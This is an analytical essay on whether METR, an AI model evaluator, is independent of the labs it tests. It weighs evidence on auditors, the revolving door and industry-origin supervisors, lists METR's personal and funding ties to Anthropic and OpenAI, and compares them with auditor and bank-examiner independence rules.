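The researchers also sent the engineering colleges to some plants outside the reform to find out how honest audits were under the old system. At those plants, 29 per cent of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they would attract less attention than a suspiciously low one. The reform cut false reports of compliance by 80 per cent. It also reduced plants' pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely plants differ), with the largest cuts at the dirtiest plants.

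The result most relevant to former insiders comes from the audit firms that worked under both systems at once, 15 of 34 in the second year. Researchers compared each firm's audits under the old and new terms and found that the reform made these firms more truthful too. The same people reported honestly at one plant and dishonestly at another, depending on who had chosen them, who paid them and whether anyone would check. Their character and careers were the same at both plants, so these could not explain the difference.

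The researchers introduced the reform as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much each part contributed. They suspect that each part depended on the others. If plants still chose their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, even with occasional checks. If nobody checked the auditors' work, a plant could pay its assigned auditor on the side. The higher fee may have helped by giving auditors more to lose.

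Gujarat's old audit market was also much more corrupt than anything METR's critics allege. Auditors there made up numbers, whereas the worry about METR is that it might soften a sentence or fail to ask a question. A second team can also check a pollution reading by measuring the same chimney ten days later. Repeating an AI evaluation takes access that the lab may not grant twice, and two honest teams may still disagree about what a model's behaviour means.

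### Overseers who hope to join the industry

The revolving door is the movement of staff between overseers and the organisations they oversee. There are two accounts of how the prospect of a job at an organisation they oversee affects overseers. On the quid pro quo account, overseers go easy on a company in the hope that it will hire them. *The Job Rating Game* (Kempf, 2019) quotes Barney Frank, a former member of the US Congress, as saying that criticising a company and then expecting a job there "goes against what we know about human nature". On the schooling account, companies hire overseers for their expertise, so ambitious overseers work harder and act tougher to gain and demonstrate it.

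The accounts make opposite predictions about people who later leave. deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014) tested these predictions in *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?*, which studied lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the agency that polices American financial markets. They traced the careers of 336 lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases of false accounting between 1990 and 2007. By the end of the study, 31 per cent had left for private law firms and 58 per cent were still at the SEC. The researchers measured each lawyer's toughness by the damages collected, whether the case also led to criminal proceedings, and whether the SEC charged the company's chief executive.

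SEC lawyers who left for law firms had been about as tough as their colleagues, and had won somewhat more in cases with damages. The difference was clearer among those who joined firms that often defend clients against the SEC, and the more a firm specialised in this work, the tougher its recruits had been. Moving from the middle of the range to the 75th percentile of specialisation was associated with 28 per cent higher damages, and with a likelihood of criminal proceedings that was 6.8 per cent higher and of a charge against the chief executive that was 7.4 per cent higher. This fits the schooling account, since these firms have the most use for someone who knows how the SEC wins its cases.

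Talented lawyers may simply be both tougher and more employable. The researchers controlled for this as far as they could, for example by accounting for law school and experience. They also pointed out that if ability were the whole explanation, every good lawyer who left would look tough, but only those who went to specialist firms did. The explanation may not matter much to the public, because either way the departing lawyers had done their jobs well.

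The researchers also found some signs of leniency. Among lawyers who later joined specialist firms, those at the Washington headquarters, who had better access to senior officials, brought fewer criminal cases. Lawyers in their last year at the SEC were less likely to charge a chief executive. Each sign appeared in only one of the three measures, and the second disappeared when the researchers compared 15 departing lawyers with their own earlier records.

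A larger gap in the data is that the SEC does not disclose whom it investigated and decided not to charge, so the data would not show whether a lawyer had dropped a case as a favour to a future employer. The researchers checked indirectly by looking at heavily publicised cases, where the SEC had little choice but to act and any leniency would have had to show up in the penalties. They found no sign of it. Published AI evaluations have the same gap, because readers don't see the tests an evaluator decided not to run or the findings it left out.

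Robert Khuzami, who ran the SEC's enforcement division before joining a large law firm, cited an academic study of SEC lawyers' careers to argue that the revolving door does not weaken enforcement. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, replied in *Former SEC Enforcer Joins Major Law Firm* that this kind of statistical analysis may miss subtle effects. Cox and Thomas (2019), in *Revolving Elites*, called the research on departing SEC staff inconclusive.

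Credit rating agencies allow a sharper test because their analysts sometimes go to work for companies they rate. Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia (2016), in *Revolving doors on Wall Street*, used other agencies' ratings to estimate what an analyst with no job in prospect would have given. Analysts who were about to switch jobs inflated their future employers' ratings, and those ratings became less informative. They did not inflate the ratings of the other companies they covered.

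Banks can also hire analysts for being accurate. Kempf (2020), in *The job rating game*, linked analysts' careers to their ratings of securitised finance, meaning loans bundled together and sold to investors. Investment banks that underwrite these securities were more likely to hire accurate analysts. Using two separate sources of variation in analysts' chances of getting a job at a bank, Kempf also found that analysts became more accurate as those chances rose. But in an earlier draft, Kempf found that analysts who later moved to a bank outperformed their colleagues in general, though not on securities underwritten by their future employer.

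The hope of a job can therefore improve an analyst's work overall and still make them more lenient toward one company. An AI evaluator who wants to work at a particular lab might examine its competitors rigorously and go easy on that lab, and averaging all of the evaluator's reports would hide this. The METR evaluator who was in talks about a job with Anthropic while assessing it was in the position in which Cornaggia and colleagues found inflated credit ratings. The bias may be weaker in AI evaluation, because a lab's safety team may want to hire the person who found the most flaws in its work, whereas a company gains from a high credit rating even if it is wrong.

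Former lab employees may be less tempted by such a job than other evaluators are, since they have already chosen to leave a lab.

### Overseers who come from the industry

Moves from industry to overseer, sometimes called the reverse revolving door, more closely resemble the career of METR's founder. deHaan and colleagues traced the lawyer's earlier career in a smaller set of 195 lawyer-case pairings. In 141 of them, the lawyer had come to the SEC from a private law firm. These cases ended no differently from the rest in damages, criminal proceedings or charges against chief executives. Lawyers from firms that had repeatedly defended clients against the SEC were no more lenient either.

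This finding supports the view that a past in the industry does little harm, but a sample of 195 could easily miss a moderate effect, and the researchers could not find earlier careers for 471 other pairings. Industry experience might also have made the lawyers both better at building a case and more reluctant to press it. In the terms used earlier, a higher *d* and a lower *r* can leave the product unchanged, so an outside observer would see no difference.

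In the SEC data, damages were also lower when the law firms on the other side employed more former SEC lawyers. Old friendships may be one reason, since an SEC lawyer facing such a firm may be arguing against friends, much as an evaluator may be questioning a founder's former colleagues. But the pattern did not appear in criminal cases or in charges against chief executives, and former SEC lawyers may simply be good at defending clients against the agency.

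Bank supervision offers the most direct evidence on leaders who come from industry, and Anthropic has likened METR's embedded staff to resident bank examiners. *The Reverse Revolving Door in the Supervision of European Banks* (Colonnello, Koetter and colleagues, 2026) covers the careers of 185 executives who sat on the boards of 13 national supervisors in ten European countries between 2002 and 2019. Almost 40 per cent had worked in finance, and about a quarter had been managers there.

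The researchers examined how banks' share prices reacted when a supervisor announced a new executive. They estimated how far each bank's return that day departed from what was normal for that bank and for the market. The shares should have risen if investors expected a former banker to be lenient, or merely to be a sensible regulator who would keep costs down. They didn't move noticeably across the 123 announcements, or across the 52 that involved people from finance.

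The result was different when the new executive had once worked for a bank he or she would now help supervise. There were 19 such appointments, linked to 21 banks. Shares in those banks rose about 0.5 per cent more than expected on the day and about 0.8 per cent more over two days, but the gain disappeared within a week. Competing banks in the same country lost value around the time of the rise. Better supervision would not easily explain why one bank gained while its competitors lost, so Colonnello and colleagues think investors expected the former employer to benefit from its closeness to the new executive.

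These prices reflect what investors believed, and the supervisors may have done nothing to justify that belief. The study is therefore more useful as evidence about independence in appearance than about independence in fact. Well-informed investors seem not to have cared whether a supervisor came from finance in general, but they briefly cared whether the supervisor came from a particular bank. If readers of AI evaluations think the same way, a founder's years at OpenAI should make them doubt a favourable report about OpenAI more than one about Google.

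In a draft, Colonnello, Koetter and colleagues (2023) also reported that before the euro area created a single supervisor in 2014, banks held less capital and grew faster where former finance executives sat on the supervisor's board. Capital absorbs a bank's losses, so this pointed to lenient supervision. In the 2026 version, they no longer find a robust link. A weak association with lower capital remains for executives who had been managers in finance, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule out either a real effect or no effect.

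In *I Just Cannot Get You Out of My Head*, Veltrop and de Haan (2014) surveyed supervisors at two Dutch financial authorities, where about half of the staff come from the financial industry. They drew on social identity theory, which holds that people see the groups they belong to as part of who they are and adopt those groups' norms. Supervisors who had worked in the financial sector were more likely to identify with it, and those who identified with it performed worse as supervisors.

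The harm was smaller among supervisors who also identified strongly with their own profession. This is encouraging for organisations that need to hire from industry, though AI evaluation is so new that evaluators have little professional tradition to identify with. Because the evidence comes from a survey, supervisors may have gone to work in the financial industry because they already admired it, rather than come to admire it by working there. Both researchers were affiliated with the Dutch central bank, which gave them unusual access to supervisors but made them insiders too.

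Veltrop and de Haan also cite James Kwak, who expects regulators to adopt an industry's view of the world when they resemble the people they regulate, share many social connections with them, and face technically complex questions. The risk is also greater if the industry has high status or a social purpose that regulators can identify with. Veltrop and de Haan thought finance met these criteria. AI evaluation seems to meet them at least as well, since many evaluators and lab safety staff have similar training, live in the same places, and believe they are working on the same problem.

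An overseer can take on an industry's outlook through the people it doesn't hire as well as those it does. A writer for ProMarket, an outlet that covers economics and regulation, found that none of the middle or upper managers in the SEC's enforcement division in January 2020 had worked for the lawyers who sue companies on behalf of shareholders. The writer suggested this was an example of "cultural capture", in which an overseer absorbs a point of view without anyone offering it anything. The figures show that recruitment was lopsided, but not that this changed any decision.

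### Which results carry over to METR

The people in these studies worked under quite different conditions from those at METR, which has no legal powers and depends on donations and free use of the labs' models.

| Overseer | Who decides that this overseer examines the company | Who pays | What the overseer can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat auditors before the reform | The plant | The plant | Report to a regulator that can close the plant |
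| Gujarat auditors under the reform | A random draw | A central pool | The same |
| Credit rating analysts | Usually the rating agency, once the issuer has hired it | Usually the issuer of the debt | Lower a rating |
| SEC lawyers | The government | The government | Sue the company |
| European bank supervisors | The law | A public authority | Enforce banking rules |
| METR | METR and the lab, which must grant access | Donors, with free model use from labs | Publish a report |

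The bias that Moore and colleagues found should carry over most easily to AI evaluators. It appeared in people whose pay did not depend on their answer and who had no power over anyone, so METR's donor funding and lack of legal authority do not protect it. Evaluators also face the kind of ambiguous question that Moore and colleagues deliberately chose, where both lenient and strict answers are defensible.

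The Gujarat trial is more useful for identifying what METR lacks than for predicting how it behaves. Donations serve roughly the same purpose as the trial's central pool, because no lab can raise or cut METR's pay according to its findings. But nobody assigns METR to labs at random, and no second team turns up unannounced to repeat a fifth of its tests. Duflo and colleagues thought that fixing only some of an auditor's incentives would let the others undermine the reform. The plants also cut their pollution in a state where the regulator often punished violations. An unflattering METR report can hurt only a lab's reputation unless a government or a customer acts on it.

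It is risky to apply the reassuring results about people from industry to METR, because they come from the SEC and bank supervisors, which have legal powers that METR lacks. A company that dislikes the SEC's lawyers cannot stop them from suing it, and European supervisors' board members usually serve for five to seven years, with limits on their dismissal. A former industry lawyer at the SEC can therefore be blunt with little risk. METR needs a company's invitation, so the same sympathy for old colleagues might do more harm there. On the other hand, a company has less to gain from winning over an organisation that cannot fine it, although a favourable report from a respected evaluator is still valuable.

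Evidence about future jobs applies to METR's staff, but the findings on rating analysts are more relevant than those on SEC lawyers. AI evaluators, like rating analysts, may end up at a company they have examined. The lawyers went on to law firms rather than the companies they had sued, and deHaan and colleagues found no lawyer who had joined a firm they had opposed in a case. In other fields, many overseers face a cooling-off period before such a move, which reduces the temptation but also makes the job less attractive to good candidates.

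Nobody in these studies founded the organisation they worked for. A lawyer who joins the SEC from a defence firm enters an agency with its own managers and habits, where any sympathy for the industry may be diluted by colleagues who don't share it. A founder chooses the first colleagues, the problems to look for and the terms for working with companies, so industry ties could matter much more than they did for lawyers or bank supervisors. The reasons for leaving could also matter more, since someone who gives up a career at a lab to found an organisation that checks labs may be more eager to criticise them than most people who change jobs.

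## The documented ties between ARC, METR and the labs

ARC and METR's ties to the labs are unusually easy to trace because the people and organisations involved have publicly disclosed many of them. However, METR's confidentiality policy covers both its funding and its relationships with labs, so it may be keeping some ties private.

Open Philanthropy, the charitable funder now called Coefficient Giving, used to disclose its staff's personal relationships with the groups it funded. According to its *Relationship Disclosure Policy*, it generally stopped in August 2017 and removed most of the old disclosures, partly to protect the privacy of staff and grantees. It kept a few that people had already discussed in public or that readers needed to understand a grant.

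Gyges, one of METR's sharpest critics, suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to publicly review its conflicts of interest. The firm could examine ties that don't appear in any published document.

### The 2017 grant to OpenAI

One of the surviving disclosures concerns Christiano, ARC's founder. In March 2017, Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a nonprofit. Under the arrangement, Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and oversee its safety and governance work with one other director.

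*OpenAI — General Support* (2017), Open Philanthropy's explanation of the grant, reports that Christiano and Dario Amodei, both then OpenAI researchers, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky. Karnofsky was also engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Dario Amodei is now chief executive of Anthropic, and Daniela Amodei is its president.

Open Philanthropy expected the "informal relationships" between the two staffs to help them communicate, and hoped the partnership would help it get to know top researchers. Supporters of former-insider evaluators make much the same argument for closeness today.

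The same document also shows the risk. Open Philanthropy named OpenAI and DeepMind as the two organisations that best fitted its criteria, and wrote that it had relied largely on its technical advisers' views. Two of those advisers worked at OpenAI. Open Philanthropy doesn't say in the document whether they advised on this grant, and it also consulted other organisations, so the advice may have been sound. But a reader can't separate the advisers' expertise from their interest in the outcome.

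Open Philanthropy later funded ARC. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a commentary on AI safety funding, puts Open Philanthropy's support for METR's predecessor at about $1.5 million in 2022. So a charity Karnofsky had co-founded was paying for his former housemate's work. This doesn't show that Karnofsky made the decision, or that a funder without such a friendship would have refused.

The tie to METR is weaker because the disclosure predates METR's separation from ARC by more than six years and doesn't mention Barnes. METR inherited part of this network from ARC, but Barnes's career at OpenAI and DeepMind is a separate tie.

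### Christiano's posts at Anthropic, in government and at OpenAI

In 2023, Christiano became one of the first five trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which chooses some of the company's directors. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the Trust would choose a majority of the board within four years. Anthropic's board picked the first trustees after a year of searching and interviews, and the trustees were to elect their own successors.

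Anthropic's trustees own no shares, take no part of the profits and are paid only for their time and service, the company said when it announced the appointment of former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke. Their job is to make the company balance its shareholders' interests against the public's, so they are closer to overseers than to executives. But someone who shares responsibility for a company may be slower to conclude that it is behaving recklessly. A trustee whose own organisation tests the company's models may also have to judge directors partly by those tests.

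ARC's founder was helping to oversee a company whose model ARC had tested. This overlap was short and ended when METR separated from ARC in December 2023. No published evidence suggests that it changed a test.

Another trustee, Jason Matheny, the head of the policy research organisation RAND, left the Trust in December 2023 to avoid potential conflicts with RAND's policy work. According to a statement reproduced in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, Christiano stayed until April 2024, when he became head of AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute. By then METR had been independent of ARC for four months.

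The government post gave Christiano, ARC's founder, a duty to the public rather than to any lab. It also put him in a senior position at an institute whose consortium of outside organisations includes METR. If this helped METR, it probably made officials more receptive to METR's methods, which wouldn't make METR more lenient towards Anthropic or OpenAI.

Christiano currently sits on the board of OpenAI's nonprofit. He does so as an individual, and METR is a separate organisation, so his duties as a director don't bind anyone at METR. His marriage to one of the lead investigators of the Hugging Face incident is a closer connection.

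If the investigation ended before Christiano joined OpenAI's board, as METR says, the investigator wasn't examining a company that their spouse helped govern. That date doesn't show when Christiano and OpenAI began discussing the seat, however. The investigator would have a clear conflict of interest in any new assessment of OpenAI.

### Karnofsky's time as METR's adviser

Karnofsky links METR to Anthropic more directly than Christiano does. In 2024, METR's *Holden Karnofsky* listed him as an unpaid adviser and disclosed his marriage to Anthropic's president and his financial interest. His Carnegie Endowment biography lists financial exposure to both Anthropic and OpenAI through his spouse.

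Karnofsky was therefore advising METR while his household stood to lose money if a damaging report hurt Anthropic. An unpaid adviser has no formal power over a report, and METR hasn't published what he advised it about. This is still the strongest individual conflict of interest in the public record, because it combined a family tie to a lab's president with a financial interest in the lab.

Karnofsky has answered this kind of concern in an online discussion. He wrote that nearly everything he advocates would lower the value of the shares he is exposed to, if it affected them at all, and that he would pause AI development worldwide if the decision were his. He added that he didn't expect this to reassure everyone. His argument is reasonable evidence about his motives, but it concerns his policy views, and someone can favour a worldwide pause and still judge the company his wife helps run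 too favourably.

Karnofsky joined Anthropic's technical staff in January 2025. Anthropic didn't announce the hiring, but a spokesperson confirmed it to Fortune (2025) after Karnofsky updated his LinkedIn profile. METR lists him as a former adviser who is no longer affiliated with it.

Holden Karnofsky works at Anthropic on its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties the company's safeguards to what its models can do, according to his profile at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (*Holden Karnofsky*). METR helped to invent this kind of policy. In September 2023, while still part of ARC, it published an explanation of responsible scaling policies and called them promising. METR says on its *Careers* page that most major AI developers have since adopted the approach.

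This creates a possible self-review problem. When METR examines Anthropic's risk management, it is partly judging an idea that it promoted and that its former adviser now develops inside the company. METR might be reluctant to conclude that the idea has failed, but it might also be quicker than anyone else to notice a weak version of it. A university group that had proposed the same policy would have the same two tendencies, so this tie comes from METR's research rather than its founder's previous jobs.

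### Board members and staff

Rajiv Dattani sits on METR's board and was formerly its chief operating officer. Bak-Coleman points out that he was also a founding adviser to Transluce, another AI evaluator. Transluce is not a lab, so this tie gives METR no obvious reason to be lenient with Anthropic or OpenAI. It could matter if Transluce had to check METR's work, as the engineering colleges checked the auditors in Gujarat, because a second team is most useful when it is independent of the first.

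METR's staff page lists names and job titles but not work histories, so it is unclear how many employees have worked at a lab. The page includes Ryan Greenblatt, who earlier worked under contract with Anthropic on a study of scheming. That study is some evidence that a person can work closely with a lab and still publish an unflattering result.

METR may draw more of its staff from the AI safety community than from the labs. In an online discussion, someone involved in METR's hiring estimated that only two or three employees had held full-time technical jobs in AI safety before joining. A critic replied that about half the names on the staff list were familiar from four to eight years around the field. Both could be right, since people can spend years attending the same events and applying for the same grants without holding a technical job. If the critic's impression is accurate, many of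 METR's staff would have known lab employees even if its founder had never worked with any.

Several prominent METR employees also previously held senior positions at Coefficient Giving, according to Gyges. This is a tie to a funder, and it connects METR to the labs only indirectly, through the funder's connections to Anthropic.

Staff can also leave METR for a lab. In autumn 2026, METR disclosed one evaluator's talks with Anthropic about a job, but it doesn't appear to have published how many of its staff have joined labs. Gyges describes METR's staff as drawing non-profit salaries, which would make a lab's offer very tempting. However, METR's careers page advertises base salaries "competitive with top AI labs". That should weaken the temptation but not remove it, because lab employees often also receive shares.

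Former employees may also still hold shares in a lab, which would be a more serious conflict of interest than having worked there. METR's About page doesn't say whether any of its founders or employees do. METR promises to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and to disclose any remaining ones in the relevant report.

### Friendships and shared offices

Gyges's evidence of friendships is METR's own disclosure that it has "strong social ties" to lab employees and works from shared offices at a research centre called Constellation. METR is candid about these ties but doesn't say how many of its staff have them, which companies they involve, or whether those staff worked on the assessment in question. Readers therefore can't distinguish a close friendship between the review's lead author and the head of the team under review, which would matter a great deal, from one between a METR accountant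 and a Google engineer, which would hardly matter to a review of Anthropic.

Gyges goes further and writes that METR's embedded staff "would mostly be hanging out with their friends or their boss' friends". Gyges bases this prediction on the general disclosure and does not identify which individuals know each other. The remark about bosses is still important because an evaluator with no friends at Anthropic may hesitate to criticise it if a manager's friends work there. A form that covers only evaluators' own relationships would not record this.

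It is unclear whether METR still works at Constellation. Gyges quoted METR's statement about working there in September 2026, but METR's About page gives no address. Six METR employees now have workspace inside Anthropic and company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Leaving Constellation would make little difference to those six, because they will meet Anthropic's staff at work anyway.

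### Donations

METR takes no money from AI companies and, according to its *Why donate?*, bans donations "made by or at the direction of" their employees. Wealthy donors often give through charitable funds that they advise but don't legally own, and without the words "at the direction of", a lab employee could ask such a fund to send METR money.

METR's stated rule on donors covers employees but doesn't mention former employees who still own shares, employees' spouses, or outside investors. An investor with a billion dollars in a lab could have a much stronger interest in METR's findings than a junior engineer there. METR may still screen such donors under its wider conflict-of-interest policy.

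METR's funding has grown quickly. In October 2024, the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED, raised about $38 million for Canary, a joint project of METR and RAND to test AI systems for dangerous capabilities. METR's share was about $17 million, according to its *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024). In August 2026, METR reported $71 million in commitments, more than four times that share.

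METR names many of its donors, including the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences, and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. The UK government's AI Security Institute also funds it, and the European AI Office pays it for technical advice on loss-of-control risks. Both public bodies have reason to want bad news about the labs as well as good, since governments need accurate warnings.

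Having many donors protects an evaluator from any one of them. In a footnote to its 2017 explanation of the OpenAI grant, Open Philanthropy warned that a group that gets most of its money from one funder may become accountable mainly to that funder. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* credits METR with deliberately moving away from Open Philanthropy for this reason, but adds that METR still depends on labs for access.

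METR publishes a good list of its donors, but the list doesn't give amounts, so readers can't tell whether one donor supplies 5 per cent of its budget or 50. In October 2026, Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asked about evaluators in general, "Who is paying for these companies to do their work?" He was quoted in a CNBC story summarised by the job site Simplify.

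### Free tokens

METR receives what it calls "significant free tokens" from AI companies, which charge for their models by the token, a piece of text about the size of a short word. It names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as companies that have provided access and tokens. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* had already acknowledged computing credits from companies.

Gyges argues that METR cannot call itself financially independent while it accepts millions of dollars' worth of tokens, the product that labs sell. Gyges is confident that METR would never resell the tokens, but thinks it could make many millions if it did. METR doesn't give their value when it describes its funding, so "millions" is Gyges's estimate.

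METR uses the tokens for evaluations, research and engineering, and how much they matter depends on the use. Tokens spent on testing the lab's own model are a cost of inspection, and providing them is no more a bribe than letting a health inspector sample a restaurant's soup. If METR had to pay for these tokens, it would mostly just run fewer tests, so free tokens probably raise the chance that it finds a problem (*d* in the earlier notation).

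Tokens for general research and engineering are closer to a gift. If METR can use Anthropic's model to write software for free, it saves money it would otherwise have to raise from donors. METR also gets used to working with that model, so it would lose time as well as money if the supply ended. METR's staff would know this even if the lab never made a threat.

Several companies supply METR with tokens, which limits the power of any one of them. If OpenAI stopped, METR could do much of its engineering with another company's models. It couldn't evaluate OpenAI's unreleased models without access to them, and that access matters more to an evaluator than the discount on tokens.

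METR could now afford to remove part of this tie. Its $71 million in new commitments comes to about $2 million for each of its roughly 35 employees, though donors may spread the payments over several years. METR could pay the normal price for the tokens it uses in research and engineering, accept free tokens only for testing the supplier's own models, and publish the value of the free tokens. These changes would answer most of Gyges's objection without reducing the number of tests.

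### The disputed money from RAND

The most complicated accusation is that METR still receives money from people with a stake in Anthropic, by way of two other organisations. Gyges makes the argument in roughly these steps:

1. The main funders of Coefficient Giving are investors in Anthropic.
2. Coefficient Giving funded a programme at RAND.
3. METR's recent funding includes $10 million from that programme.
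4. Few organisations other than METR could have qualified for the money, so Coefficient Giving probably gave it to RAND on the understanding that METR would get it.

Public records support the second step. In September 2025, Open Philanthropy gave RAND $10 million over three years for the Canary project, according to a copy of the grant description in Longterm Wiki's *RAND — AI Evaluation and Testing*. RAND's *Canary* describes the project as a collaboration with METR. METR had described it the same way when it announced the project in 2024, so anyone who funded Canary in 2025 could have known that METR was a partner.

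The grant description names RAND as the recipient but doesn't say how much RAND would keep. RAND needs money for its share of Canary, which includes biosecurity research. Its page on the project credits the Audacious Project, RAND's discretionary research funds and unnamed partners, but doesn't mention Coefficient Giving. METR's list of supporters doesn't name RAND or Coefficient Giving, though it ends with "many others". The $10 million that Gyges says METR received matches the size of the gift to RAND, but that doesn't prove it was the same money.

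Gyges admits being unable to prove the last step, but says the arrangement "feels like a shell game". The evidence suggests a less secretive arrangement. If the Canary gift is the source, its stated purpose was a project METR was known to be working on, so nobody needed a tacit understanding. This openness makes deceit less likely but the financial connection easier to establish.

Other gifts from Open Philanthropy to RAND add little to the case. Matheny could spend one gift of $10.5 million at his discretion. He divided it among a training programme, RAND's graduate school, a centre for research on China and a fund for research on technology and security. The gift may look suspicious because Matheny had been a trustee of Anthropic's Trust alongside Christiano, but neither METR nor Canary appears in the published list of uses.

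The family connection to Anthropic is also weaker here than it first appears. By September 2025, Karnofsky had been working at Anthropic for eight months, and the grant description names Trevor Levin of Open Philanthropy's AI governance team as the person who recommended the gift.

Bak-Coleman objects to the whole funding structure rather than to one payment. In his account, billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund the charities that create evaluators. He asks how people would react if the companies were BP and Shell and an evaluator depended on money from oil investors' charities. He expects defenders to reply that some of the billionaires have moved their shares into charitable vehicles, but he thinks the public would still have reason to doubt the evaluators.

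The oil comparison is a fair test of appearances, but beyond that it holds only if the funders want favourable findings. A philanthropist who holds Anthropic shares and fears losing control of AI might fund METR because it could find something alarming. These motives would conflict, and outsiders can't measure the strength of either. The comparison would be closer if oil investors had spent years funding campaigns about the dangers of oil.

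Bak-Coleman also uses METR's own policy to criticise METR. In that policy, METR tells staff to imagine publishing the full details of their conflicts and to ask whether a reasonable outsider would then have "materially less trust in the assessment". METR wrote this test for the people working on a particular assessment, but Bak-Coleman applies it to the whole organisation's funding. This goes beyond the policy's wording, though it is a natural extension of its purpose.

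METR doesn't seem to have answered the RAND argument directly. It says more generally that it relies on a wide range of independent donors, that it has never accepted funding from AI companies, and that this independence helps make its research accurate. None of this contradicts Gyges, since Coefficient Giving isn't an AI company.

If Gyges is right about the amount, the RAND money makes up about 14 per cent of the $71 million. METR would notice losing it but could survive without it. To soften a report about Anthropic to protect this money, METR would have to believe that Coefficient Giving wanted leniency and would use RAND to punish a blunt report. Neither critic offers evidence of this. METR has good reason to publish the size and origin of its large grants, but this funding chain is weak evidence that anyone has bought its findings.

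### Which ties come from the founders' careers

The last column of the table gives a judgement about which of these ties would probably remain if Barnes and Christiano had spent their careers at universities but METR did the same work today.

| Tie | Dates | Source | Still holds in December 2026? | How it might affect METR | Would an outsider-founded evaluator have it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
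| Christiano's shared house with Karnofsky and Dario Amodei | 2017 | Open Philanthropy | Unknown | Goodwill towards Anthropic's leaders, mainly through ARC | Unlikely |
| Barnes's jobs at OpenAI and DeepMind | Before METR | METR | No | Sympathy for old colleagues, or a sharper eye for their mistakes | No |
| Christiano as Anthropic trustee | 2023 to April 2024 | Anthropic | No | Leniency towards Anthropic while METR was part of ARC | Possibly |
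| Christiano's government post | From April 2024 | *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* | Probably not | More official interest in METR's methods | Possibly |
| Christiano on the board of OpenAI's nonprofit | From September 2026 | Christiano | Yes | Leniency towards OpenAI, through his spouse | Unlikely |
| Karnofsky as adviser | 2024 | METR | No | Leniency towards Anthropic | Possibly |
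| Friendships with lab staff | Disclosed by September 2026 | METR, quoted by Gyges | Probably | Benefit of the doubt for friends | Probably, in Berkeley |
| Workspace at Anthropic | From October 2026 | EconoTimes | Yes | Better detection, but growing familiarity | Yes, if embedded |
| An evaluator's job talks with Anthropic | Autumn 2026 | METR | Unknown | Leniency towards Anthropic | Yes |
| Free tokens | By 2024 | METR | Yes | More testing, but reluctance to lose the supply | Yes |
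| Coefficient Giving's money through RAND | From 2025 | Longterm Wiki and Gyges | Probably | Leniency towards Anthropic, if the funders want it | Often |
| Need for the labs' cooperation | From 2023 | METR | Yes | Softer judgement calls | Yes |

Most of the ties from the founders' careers are either old or Christiano's own, which involve METR only through ARC. The main exception is Christiano's seat on OpenAI's board, which METR could address by keeping his spouse off assessments of OpenAI. METR can't handle Barnes's past employment the same way, because she still leads the organization, but she earns nothing from that job today unless she has kept shares.

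Karnofsky's advice to METR is hard to place in either group. Christiano's career helps explain how Karnofsky became close to ARC, but Karnofsky also led one of the largest funders of AI safety, and many evaluators with no former lab employees would have welcomed his advice. The friendships are also hard to place, because some are between former colleagues and others would form anyway in Berkeley's small AI safety community.

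The strongest ties now mostly come from the work itself. Any evaluator that tests unreleased models needs a lab's permission, uses its tokens and employs people the lab would like to hire. METR has said that the need for access affected its work, but it hasn't said this about any friendship or former job. In its Frontier Risk Report, METR wrote that it depends on strong working relationships with companies, and that this influenced the design of the exercise, including an option for companies to withdraw without public notice, and smaller decisions such as which redactions to contest.

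## How METR's ties look under the independence rules of other professions

METR has no legal duty to be independent of the labs. Gyges argues that if the METR employees who deal with Anthropic had to be as independent as an accountant doing an audit, METR "would probably have to recuse itself". We can check that claim against the written rules on who may examine whom that American auditors and bank examiners work under. These rules are strict about examiners who hope to work for the institution they examine, less strict about those who have friends there, and lenient about those who used to work there.

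METR disclaimed the role of auditor in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*. But comparing it to auditors is fair now that it puts impartial assessments of companies first and Anthropic likens METR's embedded staff to bank examiners.

### What the rules require

The SEC's rule for auditors of public companies, *Qualifications of accountants* (2021) in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires independence both in fact and in appearance. Under its general standard, an accountant is not independent if a reasonable investor who knew all the relevant facts would conclude that he or she couldn't judge the client impartially. According to TXCPA's *Evaluating the Modernized SEC Rules Governing Auditor Independence* (2022), an article from the Texas accountants' society, the SEC considers whether a relationship or service does any of the following:

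- creates a mutual or conflicting interest between auditor and client
- puts auditors in the position of auditing their own work
- has them act as the client's managers or employees
- makes them advocates for the client.

Specific provisions forbid certain investments, jobs, family ties and business dealings. An accountant who breaks none of them must still meet the general standard, according to the SEC's *Application of the Commission's Rules on Auditor Independence*.

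The provision closest to the career of METR's founder covers people who leave a company and join its audit firm. The firm stays independent only if they take no part in, and cannot influence, the audit of any period in which they worked for the company. This provision would bar someone who left in June 2024 from helping to audit the company's 2024 accounts, but not its 2025 accounts.

A firm is also not independent if an audit team member's spouse, live-in partner, parent, child or sibling has a job at the client with influence over its accounts, such as president or director. The same goes for relatives of the team's supervisors, up to the firm's chief executive.

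The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 limits when an accounting firm can audit a client that has hired one of the firm's auditors. The firm cannot begin an audit if the client's chief executive, finance chief or chief accountant worked at the firm and took part in auditing the client during the previous year.

The restriction on bank examiners applies to the individual. Under 12 U.S.C. 1820(k), a senior examiner who had broad responsibility for a bank during at least two of their last twelve months in the job can't accept pay from that bank for a year after leaving. Violators risk a fine of up to $250,000 and a ban from the industry of up to five years.

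That statute doesn't cover people who move from a bank to its supervisor, but the general ethics rules for federal employees do. For a year after leaving a company, an official should stay out of specific matters involving that company if a reasonable person would question the official's impartiality, unless the agency gives permission.

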